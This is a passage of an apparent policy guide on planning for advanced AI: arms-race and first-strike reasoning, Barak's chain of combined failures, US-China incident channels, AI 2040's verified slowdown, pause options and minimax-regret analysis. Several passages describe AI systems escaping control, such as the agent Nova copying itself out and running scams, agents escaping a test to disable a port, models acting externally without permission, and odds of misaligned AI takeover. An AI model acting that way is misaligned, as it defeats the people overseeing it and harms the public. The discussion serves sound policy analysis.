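| Left for the government | £1,000,000 | −£200,000 |

The government is £1.2 million worse off. The employers have saved £4 million in wages, and if AI costs them £1 million, their profits could rise by £3 million. A 25% tax on that would bring in £750,000, leaving a gap of £450,000. If the profits go overseas, the government has to find the whole £1.2 million. The example leaves out growth and competition. Growth could close the gap if AI helped the companies produce much more, and competition could turn some of the profit into lower prices. But a finance ministry shouldn't assume that its current tax system would collect enough.

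Income support would keep people fed, and it might stop economic hardship from causing the anger that brings an authoritarian to power. It would do much less for their bargaining power, because a government that pays most of its citizens can threaten to stop. The government would find it harder to take away AI company shares that people own outright, but only while the courts still protect property.

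## Rivalry between states and several failures at once

A government that thinks it is in a race has a ready excuse to skip safety tests and keep its AI programmes secret. Rivalry can also lead more directly to disaster by starting a war, even if neither side wants one for its own sake. Suppose one state expects AI to give it a decisive military lead, but only until its rival catches up. It is tempted to use the lead while it lasts. The rival knows this, so it is tempted to attack before the lead is complete.

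### When striking first looks sensible

A short calculation shows when the state that is behind would gain by attacking. Let p be the chance it gives to the leader using its advantage to dominate it, and L the loss if that happens. An attack now costs C and has a chance s of stopping the leader. The expected loss from waiting is p × L, and the expected loss from attacking is C + (1 − s) × p × L. Attacking looks better if

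s × p × L > C

With invented values of 100 for L, 30 for C and 0.5 for s, the state attacks only if it thinks p is above 60%. If the threat of nuclear retaliation raises C above 50, the state won't attack however high it thinks p is, because p would have to be above 100%.

The formula helps to show how four variables affect the risk of war, though governments don't decide on wars this way. The first is the size of the lead. A medium-sized lead is the most dangerous, because a lead of a few weeks isn't worth a war and an attack on a rival with an enormous lead would fail. The visibility of the lead affects p, because a government that hears only rumours about its rival's systems has to guess and may guess too high. Talks can lower p if each side believes the other. Nuclear deterrence keeps C high.

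AI could weaken that deterrence by threatening second-strike forces, the weapons that let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack, such as missiles on mobile launchers. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a 2025 workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government. In its scenario "Precarious Precipice", AI in 2030 still can't match people at everything, but a sudden advance could let one side find and disable the other's mobile nuclear weapons. Barak also raises the possibility that a nuclear power might use its arsenal before AI makes defences against it too good.

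In the "Hypercompetition" scenario, the United States and China each control a superintelligence. Neither can be confident of winning without terrible damage to itself, so they might settle into a stable standoff. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think miscalculation is most likely before that standoff, while the two countries' relative strength is still changing. They also think people probably couldn't control a superintelligence, so a defence planner may find the "Precarious Precipice" scenario more useful.

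### Two endings to one arms race

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, tells a much more detailed story. In its scenario, an American company shows the government a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The president starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies. Only 200 people are supposed to know about it, but China finds out quickly and European intelligence agencies find out later, so the secrecy mainly keeps the American public from knowing.

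China merges its companies' AI efforts and stops publishing model weights. In early 2027, it steals the weights of American models. By June it has caught up, but then falls behind again. In February 2028, an American cyberattack on the Chinese project's power supply sets the project back by a month. China's president starts to fear that American missile defences, cyberattacks and drones could soon make his nuclear weapons useless. In July he proposes that both sides pause military AI. The United States refuses because it couldn't check whether China was complying.

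In the ending "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have largely automated their command systems, which retaliate within seconds. China strikes American data centres, and the United States warns that it will treat another such attack as a nuclear first strike. In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan. The United States gives China 72 hours to lift the blockade. The two countries come close to nuclear war, then agree to pause some military AI programmes, overseen by outside auditors.

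The two presidents have three days to change their minds during the blockade, but almost no time under automated retaliation. That seems to explain the different endings better than the AI systems' abilities do. The failed pause is less informative because Özcan and colleagues assume from the start that nobody can verify an agreement. A planner should ask why two governments with so much at stake didn't spend those two years developing a way to inspect each other, as they do in the deal proposed in *AI 2040*.

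### Barak's combined failure, link by link

The worked example in Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* also ends with a first strike, but it begins with layoffs. It illustrates a combined failure, or "hot mess", which he thinks is the form a bad outcome would most likely take. He gives no probability, and the prediction is fairly safe because almost any disaster with more than one cause would qualify. The example is more useful to a planner than the general prediction because she can test the links between its events.

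| Link | What feeds it | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Job losses | Employers cut staff, and people blame AI, fairly or not | Income support and good data on why jobs disappeared |
| 2. Public hostility | People see the losses but few of the gains | Benefits that ordinary people notice, such as better healthcare |
| 3. Scarce computing power | Fewer new data centres, and companies that save capacity for their richest clients | Local benefits from data centres, and capacity reserved for public services |
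| 4. A moderate attack | A terrorist group with access to a capable model | Monitoring of users, faster patching and screening of DNA orders |
| 5. A ban on general release | Panic, and officials who want the computing power for the government | A narrower response that officials prepared earlier |
| 6. Secret programmes | Only AI laboratories and security agencies have the best models | Outside evaluators, and access for courts and legislators |
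| 7. A race | Rumours about American systems, which lead China to stop publishing models and start its own secret push | Inspections and a way to explain incidents |
| 8. A first strike | One side thinks its lead in AI and robotics is large but temporary | Nuclear forces that can survive an attack, and time for leaders to think |

The first three links and the attack lead separately to the ban. Scarce computing power doesn't cause a terrorist attack, and might even make one harder. But an angry public makes panic more likely, and the shortage gives officials a second reason to restrict access. A government that prevented the job losses could still face an attack and respond with a ban. The ban is a better place to intervene, because the government controls it and everything after it depends on it.

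Barak needs to explain the seventh link further, because if the United States withdrew its best models from the market, China could gain customers and influence worldwide by continuing to publish its own. China might give this up if it feared a secret American programme. It could also publish weaker models while hiding its best, and an observer who waited for Chinese companies to stop publishing would then miss the start of the race.

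The eighth link is the weakest because Barak stops at the temptation to strike and doesn't say how the attacker would avoid nuclear retaliation. The story needs something like the sudden advance in "Precarious Precipice", or a leader who wrongly believes he has one.

### Is this like 1914?

Barak compares a combination of failures to the First World War. He points out that nobody intended a four-year global conflict, but structural problems and one immediate trigger produced one.

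The comparison is partly fair, but leaders can intend a war without intending a long one. Historians have argued for decades about how far Germany's leaders wanted to fight in 1914. Some German generals thought that within a few years Russia would be too strong to beat, so they preferred to fight sooner. Their reasoning closely resembles Barak's last link, but it makes the war look less like an accident and more like a deliberate gamble. A defence against accidents, such as a hotline, is less useful against a leader who has decided to gamble.

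The example of 1914 is also selected for its outcome. The great powers had similar alliances and armies during the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, but they didn't fight each other. So 1914 shows that a combination of tensions can end in catastrophe, but not how often it does. Nuclear weapons are another difference between then and now. The generals of 1914 could hope for a quick victory, whereas a leader today would have to expect to lose whole cities unless he thought AI had removed that danger.

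### Why combinations are hard to plan for

Barak lists six kinds of harm that could be destabilising without being catastrophic: AI safety incidents, inequality, distrust caused by disinformation and economic pain, sudden swings between promoting AI and restricting it, poor international cooperation, and nuclear powers' fear of losing their advantage. These can combine in 15 pairs or 20 triples. Because order can matter too, the triples alone give 120 possible sequences, which is more scenarios than any ministry will write.

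Serious harms are also more likely to coincide than they seem. If each of the six harms had an independent 30% chance of being serious in a given year, the chance of at least two in the same year would be 1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 58%. The real harms aren't independent, and a common cause such as very fast AI progress would make it more likely that many occur together.

Responses to these dangers can make them worse. A ban on general release, for example, increases the secrecy that frightens a rival state. Barak wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China because he thinks a world dominated by China's present government would not be free, but such a lead is also what the rival fears in the arms-race story. A backlash against AI can have an especially bad result if voters block self-driving cars and medical AI while the armed forces speed up work on autonomous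 weapons.

A planner can keep the work manageable by checking responses instead of combinations of harms. If she has one planned response to each of the six harms, she can ask how each response would affect the other five. That makes 30 questions, which a small team could discuss in a day or two.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Some steps in Barak's story already have partial counterparts in reality. Evidence of job losses is still limited to younger workers in certain jobs. But in the attack on Hugging Face, internal models acted in the outside world without permission, as they do in his story, where this helps to spread rumours about secret systems. The attack happened without any government ban.

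The two governments also agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also expected a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel within the week.

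By mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release. Sharing them could help with the visibility problem, though a government may not want to reveal how it tests military systems.

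After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account it cites is vaguer, mentioning only that AI should be kept under human control. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment seems to cover more weapons but may demand less. In the Centre for Future Generations' arms race scenario, human commanders in wargames still approve AI's plans, so they are "involved" even though they no longer do the planning.

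American policy still has conflicting aims. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting and that China threatened countermeasures. At the same summit, Trump acknowledged that AI had some bad elements but rejected any global regulation of it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

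In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could help the government respond narrowly after an attack. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could ignore it if the auditor's advice became expensive to follow.

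None of this amounts to the secret race in Barak's story, and the alert channel is an improvement if it works. But the agreements mostly cover communication, while the chip dispute gives each side a practical reason to distrust the other.

### Defences that work against combinations

An incident channel is most useful when an attack looks deliberate but isn't. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and disable a Chinese port. China would see an attack from American servers. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, but only if China believed it. China might not, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say that the AI agents had escaped. The two sides could build a record of honesty by reporting small incidents first, and could agree in advance on what technical evidence to share.

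The channel also has to survive a political crisis. Military talks between the two countries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes how unofficial meetings of experts helped officials work out how to restart the talks. The two governments should keep such meetings going as a backup and agree not to close the incident channel over a dispute about trade or Taiwan.

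A hotline can also help leaders agree on a bad policy. In another scenario by Özcan and colleagues, an AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams. The scare leads to a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents. In 2029, they use it to agree that their companies won't release more capable models to the public, though both countries keep developing them internally. In the ending "Unstable Pause", foreign safety researchers can't study the newest systems, and military work continues in secret. Each government should therefore decide before a crisis which restrictions it would propose, and check how those restrictions would affect outside oversight.

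Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments consider rules for predictable, limited sabotage and retaliation, so that one attack doesn't suddenly lead to a much larger one. This could work if both sides recognise the limits. But in the arms-race story, a cyberattack that delays China by only a month makes its president more desperate. Agreed limits on the use of AI in military decisions carry less risk, especially if they guarantee leaders a minimum time to decide.

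Governments can also prepare for moderate harms at home. After an attack that used one model, officials could suspend that model, test similar ones for the same weakness, and let the restrictions expire after 30 days unless the legislature renews them. Without such a plan in place beforehand, they are more likely to restrict everything. They also need someone the public trusts to explain quickly what happened and what is still unknown. Help for people who have lost their jobs belongs in the same plan, because ministers will find it much harder to defend a limited response to an attack if the public is already angry about AI.

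## Testing a defence inside a scenario

A government could adopt an incident channel, a 30-day limit on emergency bans and a dozen other measures without knowing whether they would work together. It could test this by putting the whole policy into a plausible story and repeatedly asking what happens next. The AI Futures Project called this "scenario scrutiny" in 2025. It thinks anyone who proposes a policy should be able to write a believable story in which the policy makes the world better.

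Scenario planning explores many futures, while scenario scrutiny looks for where a single plan fails. A plan that passes may still be a bad idea. The group compares the scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A good blueprint doesn't guarantee the contract, but a client can reasonably reject a builder who has none.

### Six weaknesses that a story can expose

The AI Futures Project lists six common faults in AI policy proposals:

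- Applause lights are proposals that sound good and contain very little. Someone who wants "democratic, multinational" development of advanced AI may try to write the first meeting and realise she hasn't decided who gets a vote.
- Bad analogies assume that AI will be like earlier technologies. Retraining makes sense if displaced workers can move to new jobs, but not if AI can soon do those jobs too.
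- Some proposals have consequences that nobody has thought through. The writer Gwern asks what the United States would actually do with a one-year lead if it "won" the race with China.
- Optimistic assumptions often require somebody to ignore their own interests, as in a treaty that neither side tries to cheat on.
- Inconsistencies appear when one part of a plan rules out another, such as a treaty that relies on inspection equipment nobody has built.
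- A policy can miss what's important. In *AI 2027*, a law that makes developers liable for harm would not tell OpenBrain whether to keep using an AI it can't trust while a rival is two months behind.

The group accepts that a liability law might still be useful against other dangers. To judge a modest policy like this, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters and asking how much the writer had to change her main story to get there. In the hospital story, the gangs run an open-weight model on their own hardware and its developer may be abroad, so the law would probably change nothing. If the gangs rented a closed model instead, the law would give its developer a reason to watch customers more closely. Switching to a closed model is a small change to one link in the story, so the health ministry could support the law, but it should pay for patching first.

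Scenario scrutiny has drawbacks too. A busy minister can read a list of principles much faster than a story, and critics may argue about details that don't affect the policy. Writers can become more confident in a plan while still skipping the parts that confuse them. The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on one story, because a policy can suit that future and fail in others.

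### What *AI 2040* assumes

AI Futures Project later tested its own proposal in *AI 2040*, a story published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal, "Plan A", to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, explains its unusual premise in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). America makes only good decisions, while all other countries follow their own interests and thwart America when that serves them. The story is therefore a fair test of whether China would accept the deal, but not of whether an American government would offer it.

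*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plot year by year. In 2027, Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029, the president proposes international cooperation and China agrees. China is worried about job losses, rogue AI, and what the United States might do with superintelligence. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

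The scenario also sketches other plans the United States might try instead. The table shows estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, of the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the government attempts each plan from early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column gives the range of estimates across five authors. Hamamoto takes these estimates from the project's supplements.

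| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra time on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to give up part of its lead | 40% | 10–20% |
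| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

In the stories for Plans B and C, the two governments fail to reach a deal because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. Plan A thus depends on an American president agreeing to inspections that many of his own officials would probably say help Chinese spies.

### Checking a rival's data centres

The deal controls computing power because chips are much easier to find than software. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and the buildings that house them need very large power supplies. The scenario counts computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

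According to Hamamoto, the first year's checks are crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them, and analysts compare buyers' records with sellers'. Within a year, the checks cover every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. The two governments send inspectors to each other's sites and pause all new training. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power.

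In the scenario, training resumes in 2030 under permanent rules that allow two kinds of data centre. Some only run finished models for customers, whose conversations stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, that slow connections between the chips could make training there extremely inefficient. Other data centres do research and training and publish nearly everything, including how each model learned its values.

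Publication is meant to let outside scientists spot a dangerous method that a small regulator might miss or a company might hide. It also makes secret loyalties harder to insert into an AI. As competitors learn from the published work, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single company or president controls all the best AI.

While writing the story, the AI Futures Project realised that the equipment for these checks had to come before the deal, and it changed its priorities. It added a crash programme called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the American programme that hurried Covid vaccines into production. A government that likes Plan A can therefore fund this work now, even if a deal with China is years away.

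The equipment may not be very expensive. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology needs one or two years of work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot system that repeats computations to check them. The pilot uses only one rack of chips, but the deal has to cover nearly all the large data centres in the world.

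### A slowdown with 50% growth

Under Plan A, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability until 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. They then pause and use those AIs to work on alignment, while people and other AIs monitor the AIs doing the work. In 2040, the countries begin moving carefully towards superintelligence.

In Hamamoto's account of the current version, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and the share of work done by AI and robots, measured by value, rises from about 20% that year to 85% in 2035. Companies pay for permits to use computing power and robots, and the money funds a "citizen's dividend" that gives each American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035.

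These figures come from the scenario's economic model, and they have varied. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten gave the dividend as $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that 50% growth in a year is realistic. Slower growth may not matter much to the deal, as long as fewer people lose their jobs too. The deal would be much harder to pay for if mass unemployment came with ordinary growth.

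The dividend is also a poor deal for people outside the United States, who get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The paper describes this as a concession to political reality. A British finance minister would have the same problem as in "Transformation Economy", because the profits and most of the permit fees would be overseas.

### What happens if the deal collapses

A deal that fails late could be worse than no deal. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast, so speed would grow roughly with the square root of computing power.

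By Hamamoto's figures, the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins and 60 billion in 2034, about 214 times as many. If the speed of AI research grows with the square root of computing power, research would be about 15 times faster. A transition from automated research to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 could then take three and a half weeks if the race restarted in 2034. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this accumulated computing power "dry tinder".

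The scenario's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government gets kill switches for the other's new data centres. In case somebody tampers with the switches, the United States also builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal breaks down, the owner would rather destroy the chips than lose them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres on the rival's own soil.

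It is unclear whether anyone would use the switches. Returning to the original 280 million in 2034 would mean destroying more than 99% of the world's AI computing power, at a time when AI and robots do most of the work. Kokotajlo accepts that this would crash the economy and calls it a last resort. But the threat may become less believable each year as both countries come to depend on the data centres, and a rival might bet that the other side won't carry it out. A government would also need a way to feed people afterwards, which seems as important as the switches themselves.

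No one can destroy an algorithm either. The participating countries try to get most of their progress from larger training runs instead of better methods, but anyone who restarted the race could still use years of published research.

### When is it safe to continue?

Under Plan A, someone has to decide when AI is safe enough to become more capable. Astral Codex Ten describes the policy as going as fast as possible without compromising on safety, and handing over some powers of government once people are "very certain" that the AIs are aligned. This leaves open who has to be certain, what evidence they need, and what happens if American scientists are satisfied and Chinese scientists aren't.

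The plan partly addresses this by requiring developers to make a case that their system is safe, making the evidence public, and allowing the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. But Alexander thinks the deal may fall apart if it goes on too long, and he points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Officials who fear that the deal will soon collapse have a reason to decide that the AI is safe before that happens. The two governments would do better to settle the tests in 2030, before either has much to gain from a particular result.

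The checks on computing power depend on people's judgement as well. Suppose inspectors can't find 0.4% of China's declared chips. The cause could be an accounting error, smuggling or a secret military project, and someone has to decide which before accusing a nuclear power of cheating. Friedman adds, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that it is wrong to call the system "trustless" because both sides have to trust the declarations, the equipment and the inspectors.

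Plan A's supporters can reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a secret programme with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo's rule leads to a similar result, since a programme with 1% of the computing power would work at a tenth of the speed and take ten years to do one year's work. The result depends heavily on the rule, though. If a tenfold cut in computing power only halved the speed of research, the same programme could do that work in four years. A secret programme could also read all the published research. In *additional research for plan a*, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret programmes and remain substantially uncertain.

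### Would any government adopt it?

Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken its promise but can't give the country a reason to keep that promise as leaders and the balance of power change. Plan A would have to survive the American elections of 2032 and 2036. It partly answers Friedman's objection by giving China reasons to join and making it fear the kill switches, but it mostly assumes that American political support will last.

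A reader raised a related objection in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that the plot works only if politicians believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that any AI policy is also a policy towards China. Most politicians may treat AI policy and China policy as unrelated. If voters are angry enough at AI companies, a candidate might also find it simpler to promise that the government will take over the companies.

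All five authors gave Plan A a 15% chance or less of being adopted, and all thought Plan D was the most likely path. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range, 5–20%, for Plan A "or something like it". Lawfare's host, Kevin Frazier, said in August that Kokotajlo's odds for Plan A had risen from 15% to 18% after the attack on Hugging Face, and that his odds for Plan D had fallen from 30% to 20%. A planner can still recommend a policy that is unlikely to be adopted, but needs another one ready in case nobody adopts it.

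Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until China signs. He now thinks domestic regulation may be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. This useful correction came from readers who objected to a particular step in the scenario.

He would like governments to go further and hold war games in which someone tries to break the plan. His example is Japan's preparation for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to attack and did terrible damage. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans wouldn't know the Japanese were coming, but the Americans did know. For Plan A, the most useful opponent might be someone playing an American president who was elected to cancel the deal.

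### Defenders can use AI too

A writer can make any defence fail by improving only the attackers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised *AI 2027* for this in his July 2025 essay *My response to AI 2027*. He argued that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Yet in the same story, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. A world with such medicine should also have much better ways to detect a virus, clean indoor air and treat people who fall ill.

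When a scenario gives attackers a new capability, it should therefore describe who else has it and how they use it. The hospital story does this only if it accounts for the AI agents that could install updates. Plan A does fairly well because its rules spread capable AI among many companies and countries, which gives defenders good tools too.

Defenders may still be too slow. An AI might design an excellent air filter in a week, but a country that can refit 500 schools a month would need five years to install it in all 30,000. An attacker needs only one finished weapon. Defenders may also be relying on the wrong AI. By the end of *AI 2027*, the system that governments would ask for help is the one planning the attack, so better technology is useful only if somebody independent controls it.

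In a fair scenario, both sides adapt at speeds the writer can justify. The writer can record when each defence becomes possible and when enough people have it, then compare the second date with the date of the attack. If refitting takes five years and that is too slow, the country can start with hospitals or stockpile masks. Comparing the dates is more useful than assuming that AI will protect everyone or that nobody will think to use it.

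### What would "pause AI" stop?

"Pause AI" is a good slogan to test in a scenario, because the writer must first specify what stops. The slogan could refer to at least six activities, and pausing each has different consequences.

| What stops | What probably happens next |
|---|---|
| Releasing new models to the public | Companies keep improving models internally, where fewer outsiders can examine them |
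| Training more capable models | Research on better methods continues, so the first model after the pause could be a large jump |
| Research on better algorithms | Progress slows a lot, but governments have to police ideas as well as machines |
| Using AI to automate AI research | People continue the research more slowly, and inspectors must check how companies use their own models |
| Building data centres and AI chips | A later race has less computing power, but hospitals and other users may face shortages |
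| Running existing models | Services that people already rely on stop at once |

A pause on public release is the easiest kind of pause to announce and perhaps the worst on its own. In Barak's combined failure, a similar ban leads to a secret race. The public might believe that AI development had stopped while the most dangerous work continued.

Plan S, the shutdown option in *AI 2040*, stops training of more capable models and research on better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and the computing power available to their users roughly doubles because companies no longer need it for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar halt and includes the text of a treaty. The paper acknowledges that the halt would give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information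 to inspectors, but argues that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* is somewhat sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. Plan S is simpler, so regulators have fewer ways to get it wrong. But *AI 2040* also says that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within a decade or so, and researchers would have made less progress on alignment because they had no stronger models to study. Someone who expects the shutdown to last has good reason to prefer Plan S.

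Narrower pauses need the same test. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested several domestic measures, including a rule that companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months. If only the United States adopted the rule, Chinese companies could automate research with models about three months more advanced than those American companies could use for the same work.

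The group answers that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and leaked methods, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This may be true, but Chinese companies might not slow much for months, and the American lead could be gone by then. A shorter delay, say three months, would leave American companies with the better research assistants but gain less time.

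## Choosing defences for several futures and deciding when to act

Restricting the best AI models makes misuse harder but can concentrate power, and releasing them widely does the reverse. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak doubts that either extreme would end well and wants narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks. A minister deciding whether to allow a release still needs a way to compare her options when she doesn't know which danger she faces.

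### Three policies in two futures

Suppose the minister can restrict the strongest models to the government and a few trusted companies, release them widely with few conditions, or release them widely while AI systems monitor how people use them. She tests each policy in one future where the main danger is misuse and another where it is concentrated power. The losses in the table are invented, and higher numbers are worse.

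| Policy | Loss, misuse future | Loss, power future | Regret, misuse future | Regret, power future | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Wide release | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Monitored release | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the future that occurs. In the misuse future, restriction is best with a loss of 2, so wide release has a regret of 9 − 2 = 7. The minister can apply the "minimax regret" rule without estimating how likely either future is. She chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is monitored release.

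If she is willing to give the misuse future a probability p, and the power future 1 − p, she can compare expected losses instead:

- Restriction: 2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p
- Wide release: 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p
- Monitored release: 4

Monitored release has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2/7 and 5/7, or roughly 29% and 71%. Advisers who estimate p at 35% and 65% would therefore choose the same policy, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement.

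If monitoring works less well and monitored release loses 6 in both futures, its maximum regret is 4, which is still the lowest. But it never has the lowest expected loss, because restriction does better whenever p is above 3/7 and wide release does better whenever p is below 4/7. Every possible value of p falls in at least one of those ranges.

The rules give different answers because an average lets a good result in one future offset a bad result in the other. At p = 50%, restriction has an equal chance of a regret of 0 or 7, which averages 3.5. Monitored release has a regret of 4 in either future. Someone who minimises expected loss chooses restriction, while someone who minimises maximum regret chooses monitored release, accepting an average regret 0.5 higher to avoid a possible 7.

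Minimax regret is attractive when nobody trusts the probabilities, but adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose monitored release would lose 8 in either future. Its maximum regret is 6, so it still beats restriction, whose maximum is 7. Then an official proposes a total ban on AI, which would lose 0 in the misuse future and 20 in the other. Nobody wants the ban, but including it raises the regret of monitored release in the misuse future to 8. Restriction's maximum stays at 7, which is now the lowest, so a minister following the rule would choose restriction. She should check whether her answer depends on an option she would never choose.

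### Running one plan through many futures

Real plans face more than two futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a way to handle this in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, and Lempert and his colleagues developed it into "robust decision making". Analysts start with a proposed policy rather than a forecast. They build a computer model of the policy's effects, run it with hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, and mark the runs in which the policy fails. Then they look for a simple description of the failures, change the policy and repeat the process.

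Water agencies have used the method to find, for example, that a plan fails mainly when rainfall drops and imported water also becomes scarce. They can then discuss how to protect against that combination without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The health ministry that needs 36 months to build up outbreak detection and vaccine production could do a very small version of this by hand. The ministry is late if an attacker is ready before then. The attacker has to wait for a dangerous closed model to exist, then for an open-weight model to match it, and then do the physical work. The ministry tries 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months for the closed model; 3, 6 and 10 months for the open-weight lag; and 3, 6 and 12 months for the physical work, which gives 45 futures when combined.

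| Months until the closed model | Late futures, out of 9 | Late if the open-weight lag doubles | Late if the programme takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 18 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 45 futures | 19 | 10 | 3 |

The ministry is late in 19 of the 45 futures, and in 16 of those the closed model arrives within 18 months, so the plan is weakest when the model arrives early. Building faster helps more than doubling the lag, which would also be very hard to arrange. However, the ministry shouldn't report a 42% chance of being late, because it chose the futures to cover a range and some may be much more likely than others.

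Published applications of the full method to AI policy are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that perform reasonably well across many futures, but they reach them by argument, not simulation. The method needs equations that link a policy to its results. Water engineers have long records of rainfall and river flow, but nobody has a tested equation for how restricting AI models changes the chance of a coup, so for now the method suits questions about timetables and budgets better than questions about politics. If the analysts leave out an important factor, simulating more futures won't reveal it.

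### Do any measures help in every future?

Barak thinks several measures would be good in most cases. They include safety research, stronger defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, laws against AI surveillance and power grabs, better AI for oversight bodies, AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and wide sharing of the economic gains. Sarma and colleagues add government expertise, the ability to evaluate models, tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination.

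Even a measure that helps in every scenario can have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues set out the case against preparing too eagerly. Poor rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage useful research without anyone noticing the loss. And if a small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a safety measure, it can justify almost any amount of spending.

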